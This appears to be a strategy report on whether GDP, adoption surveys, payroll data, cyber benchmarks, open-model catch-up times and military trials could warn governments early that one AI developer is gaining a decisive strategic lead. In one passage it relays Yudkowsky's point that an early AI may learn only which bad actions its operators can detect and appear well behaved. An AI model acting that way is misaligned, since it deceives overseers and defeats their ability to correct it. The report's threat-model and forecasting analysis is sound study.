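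These errors reduce measured *growth* only if the missing share of output is increasing. If the accounts always missed 5% of output, the growth rate would be right. AI could well increase the share, since it is changing quickly and people use much of it free or inside companies. But a large gain across the whole economy would be difficult to miss this way, because most output is things like food, housing and medical care that people pay for.

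### The dynamo and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity. Electric motors then supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only about 3% of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach half, and factory productivity began to surge only then.

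David's comparison did well as a forecast. American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, about five years after he wrote, and stayed high for around a decade. But the comparison offers little help with timing, because the same reasoning would have sounded just as good in 1975, twenty years too early.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain why a new technology may make productivity look worse at first. To use it well, a company has to redesign its work, retrain staff and organise its data. These investments pay off later, but the accounts mostly record only their costs.

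A hypothetical company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign the work around AI, and the redesign later raises everyone's output by 20%.

| Stage | Workers producing goods | Measured output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| During the redesign | 90 | 90 | 0.90 |
| After the redesign | 100 | 120 | 1.20 |

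The company appears to lose 10% of its productivity and then gain 33%. In fact it was no less productive during the redesign, when it was also making something of value that nobody counted, and the true gain is 20%. Across the economy, measured productivity traces a curve like the letter J. By the authors' estimate, counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would put the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure. (Their measure allows for capital as well as labour.)

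The J-curve convincingly explains why weak statistics can accompany a useful technology. It is less helpful for judging whether a particular technology is useful, since a company that wasted its money on AI would show the same dip. Only the later rise distinguishes a useful technology from a wasted investment. In the mixed case, where AI spreads slowly before it becomes decisive, that rise might come after the decisive system arrives.

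AI researchers expect a long delay between AI's capabilities and their economic effects. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Question wording can shift such forecasts by a decade or more, but it is unlikely to explain a 69-year gap.

### Adoption, jobs and software

Surveys and payroll records can show AI's effects sooner than GDP because they cover narrower groups. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Until late 2025, the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, the share was about 18%. With the new wording, the share rose to 22% over eight months of 2026.

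At that pace, changing the question raised measured adoption by as much as 16 months of real growth would have. Joining the two series would show a sudden acceleration that never happened. The survey also counts a shop whose owner asks a chatbot for slogans the same as a bank that uses AI for half its paperwork, so it shows how widely AI has spread but not how much each business uses it.

In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) models the share of work that AI does as the share it could do multiplied by the fraction of that work companies have handed over. Low adoption can therefore hide a leap in capability. If AI could do 60% of all tasks and companies had handed over a tenth of those, it would do 6% of all tasks. A much better AI that could do 80% would raise that share only to 8% until companies handed over a larger fraction.

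Effects on employment may also be hard to see at first. Chen expects hiring freezes to come before layoffs, which appear in unemployment claims, and lower wages, which appear in pay data. Freezes are the hardest of the three to observe because a decision not to hire doesn't lead to an unemployment claim.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this kind of effect in their "Canaries" study. They used monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI with their peers, allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of the comparison group. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

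The gap is large, and the records are much more current than the national accounts. The comparison within firms rules out some explanations other than AI, such as a bad year for one employer, but not all of them. Technology companies hired many junior programmers during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so they might have cut back on beginners in these jobs even without AI. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would show that employers are replacing some inexperienced staff or no longer need them, which is consistent with ordinary diffusion.

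Studies of output suggest why such changes have not yet transformed productivity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. People still have to test the code, decide what is worth building and persuade someone to use it.

An analyst would have found a dramatic change by measuring code but very little by measuring downloads, and neither finding would have been wrong about the economy. But a developer automating its own research doesn't need downloads, so for that purpose the early stages of the chain from code to downloads matter more than the late ones that economists usually care about.

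Chen proposes watching the gap between growth in output and growth in workers' total income, which he calls "Ghost GDP". If machines did more of the work, output could grow while wages stagnated. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 53.0% of business output as pay, the lowest share since records began in 1947. But the share was already at a record low at the end of 2025, and its decline began long before modern AI, so the new record is weak evidence of any effect from AI. Chen presents his model as a stress test, not a forecast.

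### Payrolls, revenue and market prices

Payroll companies could tell a government within weeks if employers stopped hiring in a particular occupation. Their clients are not a perfect sample of the economy, and their records contain no measure of output. The records would be most useful for seeing how workers are faring.

AI companies' revenue is faster still and has far less noise relative to its growth. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold within a year, which no plausible accounting error could explain. Revenue is therefore an excellent indicator by the detection formula, but it has little to do with whether one actor is gaining a decisive lead, because selling AI to many customers is a form of diffusion. Revenue might even grow more slowly at the company closest to such a lead, if it moved chips from its customers to its own research. One company taking nearly all the industry's revenue would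 be stronger evidence of a decisive lead, but a popular product could also cause that.

Market prices respond within seconds, and they reflect what investors expect as well as what has happened. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, argue that long-term interest rates, after allowing for inflation, should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. A standard formula in economics puts the rate at

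*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

where *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *ρ* measures impatience and *θ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. The argument also works for catastrophe, since nobody saves for a retirement they do not expect to reach.

A one-point rise in interest rates could come from higher government borrowing or from AI companies borrowing to build data centres. A rate as high as 11% would be hard to explain without some extraordinary expectation. Even so, it would show only that investors expected rapid growth or disaster, and they could expect rapid growth if AI were a general-purpose technology.

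Share prices might respond more directly to a decisive lead, especially if employees who knew of a breakthrough traded on it. But they could move in either direction. A company about to gain power over every rival could be worth almost any sum, or its government could take it over and leave shareholders with little. Investors might also see no point in winning a bet if the winner of the AI race decided who kept their property. Most importantly, share prices reflect only what traders know or suspect, so they may contain no information about a new model during the two months or more in which a laboratory keeps it to itself.

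### Power that does not pass through GDP

Better and faster statistics could still miss a decisive weapon, because a weapon does not need a market to matter. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over several years, less than 1% of what the United States produced in 1944 alone. The national accounts recorded its wages, concrete and electricity much as they recorded those of any other wartime factory. Even perfect figures would not have shown that the project's factories could produce a bomb capable of destroying a city.

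The headline productivity figure would miss a military breakthrough because it leaves out general government. BLS calculates it for nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP. If an army used AI to plan its operations with half the staff, or to find every missile launcher a rival owned, the figure would not change. GDP does include the army, but values its output largely at the cost of its pay and equipment, so the army with half the planners would appear to produce less.

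A breakthrough inside a private laboratory would be nearly as hard to see. Suppose it made a developer's research worth an extra $30 billion a year. Even if the national accounts captured all of that gain, it would be only 0.1% of GDP in an economy of about $30 trillion. That is smaller than a single BEA revision in late 2025, which cut estimated growth by 0.7 points at an annual rate and so lowered that quarter's GDP by nearly 0.2%.

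Economic statistics remain a good basis for decisions about the economy. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can adjust workforce policy in response to observed job losses and productivity changes, but should base security measures on what AI systems can do. They add that even yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrived in the late 2020s. A retraining programme that starts a year late may still help most of the people who need it. But a government that waits for the same figures before securing its laboratories could correctly conclude that nothing unusual had happened in the economy while a rival was already copying an important model.

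## The case that warning will come in time

Economic figures could still give a government enough notice if AI transformed the economy several years before it gave anyone a decisive lead. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that events would probably happen in this order. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Christiano's post revisited the economist Robin Hanson's older arguments for a gradual takeoff and added new ones, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

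### Weaker systems before powerful ones

Christiano observes that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. He argues that an AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful one would bring economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If so, the world would be changing rapidly and people would be alarmed before the most powerful systems arrived.

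Christiano argues that AI developers aim directly at usefulness and should therefore improve it step by step. Human evolution seems to be a counterexample, because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost none of our effect on the world. He replies that evolution did not select either species for technological ability, so that ability could increase suddenly as a side effect of something else.

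Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the post online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a far more abrupt takeoff, answered that a fairly small number of genetic changes gave humans a huge range of new abilities at once, so such jumps are possible whatever evolution was selecting for. That seems right, but it does not show that AI developers will come across one before they have sold many weaker systems. So far they have sold many, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily as they did so.

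### How much time the doublings would leave

Christiano put his view in a form that others could check. He predicted that world output will complete a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. Output doubles in eight years if it grows 9% a year, in four years at 19%, in two at 41% and in one at 100%. It now grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Growth of 19% a year would be noticeable with less than a decade of data.

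The prediction could come true and still leave little time. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part grows much faster, it may stay too small to affect total output until AI is nearly powerful enough to transform the world. A reader's reply calculates a simple case in which AI output is a perfect substitute for human output and triples every year. World output then first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% of human output to 300%. The table works backwards from that year and holds human output constant.

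| Year | AI output at the start, as a share of human output | Growth in total output during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth before the doubling year | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Third before | 3.7% | 7% |
| Second before | 11% | 20% |
| Last before | 33% | 50% |
| Doubling year | 100% | 100% |

Total output rises 1.98-fold over the four years before the doubling year. Ordinary growth in human output would bring that above twofold, so Christiano's prediction holds. But 7% growth could be mistaken for a strong recovery from a recession, and a government that waited for a full year of 20% growth would have less than a year left when the figures were published.

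If AI output grew fivefold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI output was only a third of human output. Total output would have grown 1%, 5% and 25% in the three years before, so the prediction would fail. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than fivefold a year. But one company's revenue is a poor measure of AI's total output, and such growth is easier from a small base.

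Other forecasts of a gradual takeoff are also short in calendar time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. In the model, significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Four years is too short for the slowest responses, such as replacing military encryption. The objection that a smooth curve can be fast therefore works against anyone who takes "gradual" to mean "slow", but it does not show that there would be no warning.

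Yudkowsky doubts that the economy would provide even this much warning. He expects world output to stay near its usual trend until superintelligence arrives, because regulation and reluctance to adopt weaker systems will limit their effect. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar reasons for expecting slow diffusion. If they are right about how slowly organisations change, AI could become very capable before world output rose much above its trend, which would make Christiano's economic signal less dependable.

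### Rivals at similar levels

Having several strong developers makes it more likely that somebody will build and sell the slightly worse version first, and harder for any one of them to get far ahead in secret. If five equally good developers reach a new ability on random, independent dates within the same 12 months, the second will follow the first by two months on average. With only two developers, the average gap is four months.

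Anthropic expected rivals to need at least six months to match Claude Mythos Preview, but by May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done about as well on several of AISI's cyber tests. Anyone who had missed the first model's significance had a second chance to notice it within weeks.

A close rival makes a decisive lead less likely, but may not make one easier to detect in advance. If the second developer reveals the ability two months after the first reached it, outsiders learn about it two months late. The example also assumes that reaching the ability first does not speed up a developer's later progress. If the new ability is the automation of AI research, the leader could use those two months to widen the gap, and past gaps would be a poor guide to the next one.

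### Jumps in past technologies

Historical data can be used to test how often technological progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for developments that arrived much earlier than past trends predicted. The researchers collected possible examples from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They then found historical data for related measures, extrapolated each past trend and calculated how many years early the new development had come. In their illustration, a measure that had been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so they count it as a jump of 95 years.

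They called a jump *large* if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and *robust* if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

| Result for the 38 trends | Number of trends |
|---|---|
| At least one jump of ten years or more | 20 |
| At least one large jump | 15 |
| At least one large and robust jump | 12 |

All the large, robust jumps came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat 12 in 38, or 32%, as a loose upper bound for technological trends in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counted "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the paper supposes they might, the rate would be four in 50, or 8%.

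The study included two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest. Neither jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress at once. Jumps were concentrated in trends that tracked a particular feature of a product, such as the size of ships. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of 4.6 jumps for each of these 16 trends, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The study supports Christiano's expectation that most progress is gradual.

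It gives much less reassurance about warning time, because it measures jumps in years of earlier progress, and AI now progresses a great deal in a year. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold. A model that arrived a year ahead of trend, with a horizon eight times as long as expected, would not count as a jump, but a government that had been counting on that year of warning would get none.

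Whether the atomic bomb looks like a sudden jump depends on the measure. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But per unit of energy released, the bombs were no cheaper than earlier explosives.

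| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, including the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |

The comparison is rough because the figures for atomic weapons cover the whole bomb, while those for ordinary explosives cover only the explosive. AI Impacts also calls its evidence on cost weak, but it found no sign of a sudden gain in cost-effectiveness.

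AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the measures people care about most may change smoothly, because people search hardest for improvements on them and usually find many small ones. A participant in the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that analysts can make almost any breakthrough look gradual if they may choose the measure and the period after the fact. The objection is a good one here, because someone who had tracked cost per ton of TNT equivalent would have seen nothing unusual in 1945, even though a single aircraft could then destroy a city.

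AI companies have spent years openly improving and selling weaker systems, which makes warning more likely than it was with the atomic bomb. A few years before the first atomic weapons, even physicists generally thought them impossible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that people seem to have discovered the possibility only after such weapons were already worth building, so nobody had been making and selling weaker ones. A wholly new AI method could still surprise everyone, as fission did.

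### The cyber trend as a test

AI's ability to attack computer networks is a good test of the continuity argument because it has military uses and a government body, AISI, measures it regularly. AISI estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it did not depend on one surprising result.

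In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends". AISI could not tell whether the results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks left little room to measure higher performance. Only six took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process.

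AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview was completing eight-hour tasks little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon, and AISI's results may not carry over to well-defended networks, but such errors would have to be very large for the model to fit either trend.

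AISI had a useful warning. By February it knew progress was faster than it had thought, and it tested Mythos Preview before most people could use it. The public was worse informed, because the February estimate was internal and AISI published it only in May, after both models had overtaken it. AISI's first trends report was public, and in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, called it the most robust public evidence on the pace of AI from any government body so far.

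Whether the notice was early enough depends on what the recipient had to do. Anthropic's restrictions gave the organisations with access about two months to find and fix weaknesses before a public model of the same class appeared, which was useful for urgent repairs. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* mentions a plan by the British intelligence agency GCHQ for a national, AI-powered cyber defence, which may take five years, so a few months' warning would come far too late for it.

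OpenAI's classifications followed a similar pattern. Its safety framework has two levels for dangerous cyber ability, High and Critical. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed that it was. Outsiders had nearly seven months between the first announcement and the confirmation, and 25 days between the second and the confirmation. The weaker system came first, as Christiano would expect, but a response that took nine months would have been too late even if it had begun in February.

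These signals were about cyberattacks in general. Two rival companies made the leap within weeks of each other, which suggested, if anything, that the capability would spread rather than give one actor a decisive lead.

Some observers thought the alarm over Mythos was exaggerated. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited a graph by the technologist Ramez Naam on which the model was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He argued that METR's time horizons covered only software and required only 50% success, and that the gains probably came partly from tools such as code interpreters and would carry over poorly to work that is hard to verify. But Todd pointed out that on Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter replied that both readings used the same underlying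 data.

Marcus had good reason to say that a leap in cyber ability was not a leap in everything. But his point about reliability does little to weaken AISI's results, because AISI required 80% success and still ran out of hard tasks. METR also found later that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, which makes the broader trend look less ordinary than it did in May. For strategic warning, an average that stays on trend is not very reassuring if the one ability that matters has moved far above it.

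### From capability to military effect

The weakest part of Christiano's argument is his claim that a slightly weaker AI would have almost the same military capabilities. Yudkowsky objects that a system with 95% of the technology may not have even 10% of the effect. A nuclear reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction existed only about an hour before the first one that did. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% slower than their first successful one.

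He adds that people who have a nearly sufficient system may have a reason to hide it. Showing it would attract attention without winning them anything, so they would wait until it was good enough. For example, a state that could destroy 90% of a rival's missile launchers could not safely attack, and a demonstration would only prompt the rival to build more launchers or hide them better.

Yudkowsky chose examples that suit his case, as AI Impacts chose trends that were likely to jump. His examples still show, as he argues, that smooth technical progress does not guarantee smooth effects, because showing this requires only some real cases.

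A sudden effect can still be predictable. One of AI Impacts' ten events was the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, which cut the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Such a missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The fastest aircraft crossing by 1945 averaged 288 knots. Grace points out that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast the leap.

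That forecast was possible because physics fixed the threshold and rocket speeds were a reasonable guide to progress towards it. In a contest over hidden launchers, the defender can raise the threshold by adding launchers, and the attacker will keep its success rate secret. The continuity argument therefore works better for a weapon whose precursors are visible in tests than for an ability that a state can develop and measure in private.

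### Signs that people ignore

Even a clear sign is useless if nobody acts on it. Christiano expects people to be alarmed by the time very powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that Covid had spread in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had secured most of their own doses, and regulators kept to their usual pace. He concluded that governments do react to a crisis, but may not take the measures that specialists consider obvious.

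He also warns that people may misread a precursor as good news. Suppose an early AI learns to avoid actions that its operators would recognise as bad. The operators may conclude that it is well behaved, when it has only begun to learn which bad actions they can detect. American analysts similarly explained away the Soviet calcium shipments in 1947.

Covid is a weaker example than Yudkowsky suggests. Governments closed schools and borders within weeks in 2020 despite the enormous disruption, so they could act drastically once the danger was plain. They failed mostly in when they acted and which measures they chose. The objection therefore shows that visible signs don't guarantee a good response, but it doesn't refute the claim that they make some response much more likely.

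American policy on AI in 2026 fits this reading. If Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, prompted the White House framework for reviewing advanced models, the government responded in less than four months. But the framework was voluntary and did little about the systems that companies were already using internally.

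## Which indicators could separate the two cases early

A decisive lead requires an AI system strong enough to defeat a rival's defences (capability), no rival able to match it in time (exclusivity), and a way to turn it into military power before the lead ends (conversion). Benchmarks, time horizons and chip counts are mostly indicators of capability.

Suppose an analyst gives capability a probability of 80%, and exclusivity and conversion 50% each. If the three are independent, the probability of a decisive lead is 20%. Becoming certain of capability would raise it only to 25%, while becoming certain of exclusivity or conversion would raise it to 40%. The three are not fully independent, but the analyst would still learn most about the outcome from evidence on exclusivity and conversion.

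### Six candidates compared

The table compares six possible indicators. A *held-out* task is one that developers have not seen, and an *end-to-end* task runs from the first step to the final result.

| Indicator | Does it diverge before the threshold? | Who can see it? | How late does it arrive? | Can someone manipulate it? | Condition tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research progress per unit of compute | Yes, if the rate keeps rising | Developers | Months | Yes, by choosing the tests | Capability |
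| Step-by-step scores on held-out end-to-end tasks | Weakly, since they rise in both cases | Evaluators with access | Weeks after access | With difficulty | Capability |
| Gap between internal and public models | Weakly | Developers | Months, for outsiders | Easily, by timing releases | Exclusivity, in part |
| Compute given to internal research | Weakly | Developers and, in part, cloud providers | Up to ten months, in public filings | Yes, through accounting categories | Capability |
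| Catch-up time | Yes, if it keeps growing | Anyone, for released models | Months | Yes, by timing releases or training for the tests | Exclusivity |
| Realistic military trials | Yes, if AI reverses the result against an opponent who adapts | The armed forces involved | Months, and perhaps never in public | Yes, by restricting the opponent | Conversion |

Research progress per unit of compute is the most promising of the capability measures, because a self-reinforcing loop would make it accelerate. Chan and colleagues suggest estimating it by comparing models that developers trained or ran with different amounts of compute. But some improvements help more at larger scale. In a comparison they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient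 in runs of 3 × 10^16. A developer could therefore seem to be getting better at research when it had only bought more chips. The measure also leaves out the best score anyone can reach. The compute needed to score 50% on some test might fall every year while the best models stayed at 75%.

Step-by-step scores show how far a model gets on a task it cannot yet finish. They are more trustworthy when the task is kept private. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 points on the public SWE-bench Verified, but by 34 points on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Part of the difference between these gaps may come from faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which hold down the scores of strong models.

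### Catch-up time

If AI-assisted research lets the leader extend its lead, as the dominance doctrine predicts, rivals should take longer to match each new advance than the last. If they can copy, steal or rediscover methods as fast as the leader finds them, the time they need to catch up should stay about the same or shrink.

Most of the available data compare closed models with open-weight ones, which mostly come from Chinese companies. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. It rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's. The open models also trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index. The leading models take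 six or seven months to gain 8 points, so the six-month figure seems more accurate.

*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks to measure the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed them 4.3 months later. By this method, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests.

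The difference probably arises because developers of open models train harder for public tests. But the private figure may be too high. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these hosts sometimes run the models badly. The analysis also counts FrontierMath as private, although OpenAI had access to most of its problems.

AISI and CAISI have used their own tests to measure how far behind open-weight models are. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) each give a newer estimate.

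| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, single cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

These figures do not show a clear trend. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, but AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. So far, this record somewhat favours the diffusion case.

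A lag that doubled within a year would be better evidence than most indicators provide. Suppose the analyst thinks this has a 60% chance of happening in the decisive-advantage case and a 15% chance in the diffusion case. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing it happen would raise her probability for the decisive-advantage case from 20% to 50%.

She would also have to rule out other causes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Chinese lag could reach nine months because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips abroad and American companies have made distillation harder. (Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation.) If such measures made a doubling 40% likely even in the diffusion case, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and her estimate would rise only to 27%.

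### Why the lag can mislead

When a leader speeds up, the lag in months does not change at first. Suppose the leader and a follower both gain 15 points a year on Epoch's index, with the follower four months behind, and then the leader alone doubles its pace.

| Months since the leader sped up | Lag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 5 |
| 2 | 4 months | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 months | 10 |
| 8 | 6 months | 15 |
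| 12 | 8 months | 20 |

For the first four months, the follower is still reaching scores that the leader reached at the old pace, so the lag stays at four months while the gap in points doubles. An analyst watching the gap in points would see the change sooner, although Epoch's estimate of that gap is uncertain by a few points.

A more serious weakness of the method of starting and stopping clocks is that it counts a lead only after an open model has closed it. If a developer took a permanent lead, its new scores would never enter the data, and the published lag would continue to reflect older leads.

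The answer also depends on what counts as catching up. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July. It completed The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. That was a little over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to complete it. However, Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. The best American models averaged 28.5.

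Kimi K3 was much further behind in writing attacks on a web browser's software. It never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best American models did on about 20 of 41 tasks. An analyst could therefore report the same model's lag as three months, five months, or longer than anyone can yet measure. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible explanation for the shortfall.

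If rivals depend on distillation, past catch-up times are a poor guide to how quickly they could match an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company can train on its answers. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, the measured lag would also shrink, because rivals would be catching up with an older product. Rivals could then appear close behind even if the leader's unreleased models were far ahead.

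### What a military trial would have to show

Breaking into a network is only part of a military operation. In an attack on air defences, a model might have to get into the network while the defenders resist, switch off the radars as the aircraft arrive, and keep them off until the aircraft have passed. A test of whether hacking ability converts into military results would therefore compare how many aircraft got through with the model and without it.

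An army could compare planning staffs with and without AI, as Chan and colleagues propose for research teams. The opposing side would need to be free to change its tactics and learn from earlier rounds, because an advantage that disappears once the enemy adapts is unlikely to be decisive. The organisers would also need to choose the measure of success beforehand, so that they couldn't pick whichever result looked best.

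A large effect would take few trials to find. Suppose the attackers normally win half of their exercises. If AI raises that share to 70%, the organisers need about 90 exercises with AI and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If AI raises the share to 95%, they need only about a dozen of each.

Showing that an attack could disarm a nuclear power would take far more evidence. If about 300 attempts to find and destroy a launcher all succeeded, that would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 99%. At a 99% success rate, an attacker facing 100 launchers would still probably miss at least one. Exercises could therefore reveal a large advantage in conventional war long before they could justify a first strike.

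Public cyber tests provide some evidence about conversion. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. But The Last Ones, one of these tests, has no active defenders, and its designers planted a route to the target, so it leaves out most of what an opponent would do in a war.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that the best closed models are clearly better at turning technical skill into sustained operations. It attributes their advantage more to reliability and efficiency over long tasks than to basic cybersecurity knowledge. If that is right, rivals could match a leader's scores on short tests well before they could match its ability to sustain operations.

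The breach of Hugging Face in July showed that OpenAI's agents could also succeed outside tests. But a company that hosts AI models is a much easier target than a military command network.

A trial could come early or late, depending on the weapon. If AI mainly improved logistics and planning, an army would need years of exercises to benefit from it, which would give observers many chances to notice. But if a model could disable an opponent's forces by hacking, the decisive trial might come only weeks before an attack. A government would also have good reason to classify a successful trial, so a lack of published successes is weak evidence that there have been none.

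### When several indicators share one cause

Sarma and colleagues argue that combining several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure. Chan and colleagues also expect their metrics to work best together, because one can make up for another's weaknesses. This is good advice if the signals go wrong for different reasons, but if their errors share a cause, agreement among them can create false confidence.

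Suppose the analyst sees three signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, their combined ratio is 27, which raises her estimate from 20% to 87%. If all three always appear together, the ratio stays at 3 and her estimate rises only to 43%.

Real signals are rarely exact copies of one another, but several signals of the same fact still add little to the first. Suppose the chance that one developer finds a much better training method is 64% in the decisive-advantage case and 20% in the diffusion case. Each of three signals appears 90% of the time if the developer has found the method and 2% of the time if it has not. One signal is then about 3.0 times as likely in the decisive-advantage case as in the diffusion case, and all three together are 3.2 times as likely. A hundred more such signals would not raise the ratio above 3.2, because they could only make the analyst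 surer that the developer has found the method, which is itself 3.2 times as likely in the decisive-advantage case.

CAISI estimates a single number for each AI model's ability from benchmarks in cyberattack, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose this simple statistical method partly because the method predicts results well, so high scores in all five fields may reflect one general improvement.

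Sarma and colleagues give three signals their highest robustness rating: growth in compute, growth in investment, and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. The rating measures consistency and independence, not accuracy. But investors pay for the compute, and some forecasters calculate their dates from it, so a surge of investor enthusiasm could move all three.

A shared cause can also push indicators in opposite directions. If a developer withholds a model over safety concerns, the gap between its internal and public models grows, and so may the share of compute it uses internally. Both changes look like signs of a decisive lead. Meanwhile, rivals catch up with its older public model, which looks like diffusion. An analyst who treated these as three separate findings would mistake a single safety decision for mixed evidence about strategy.

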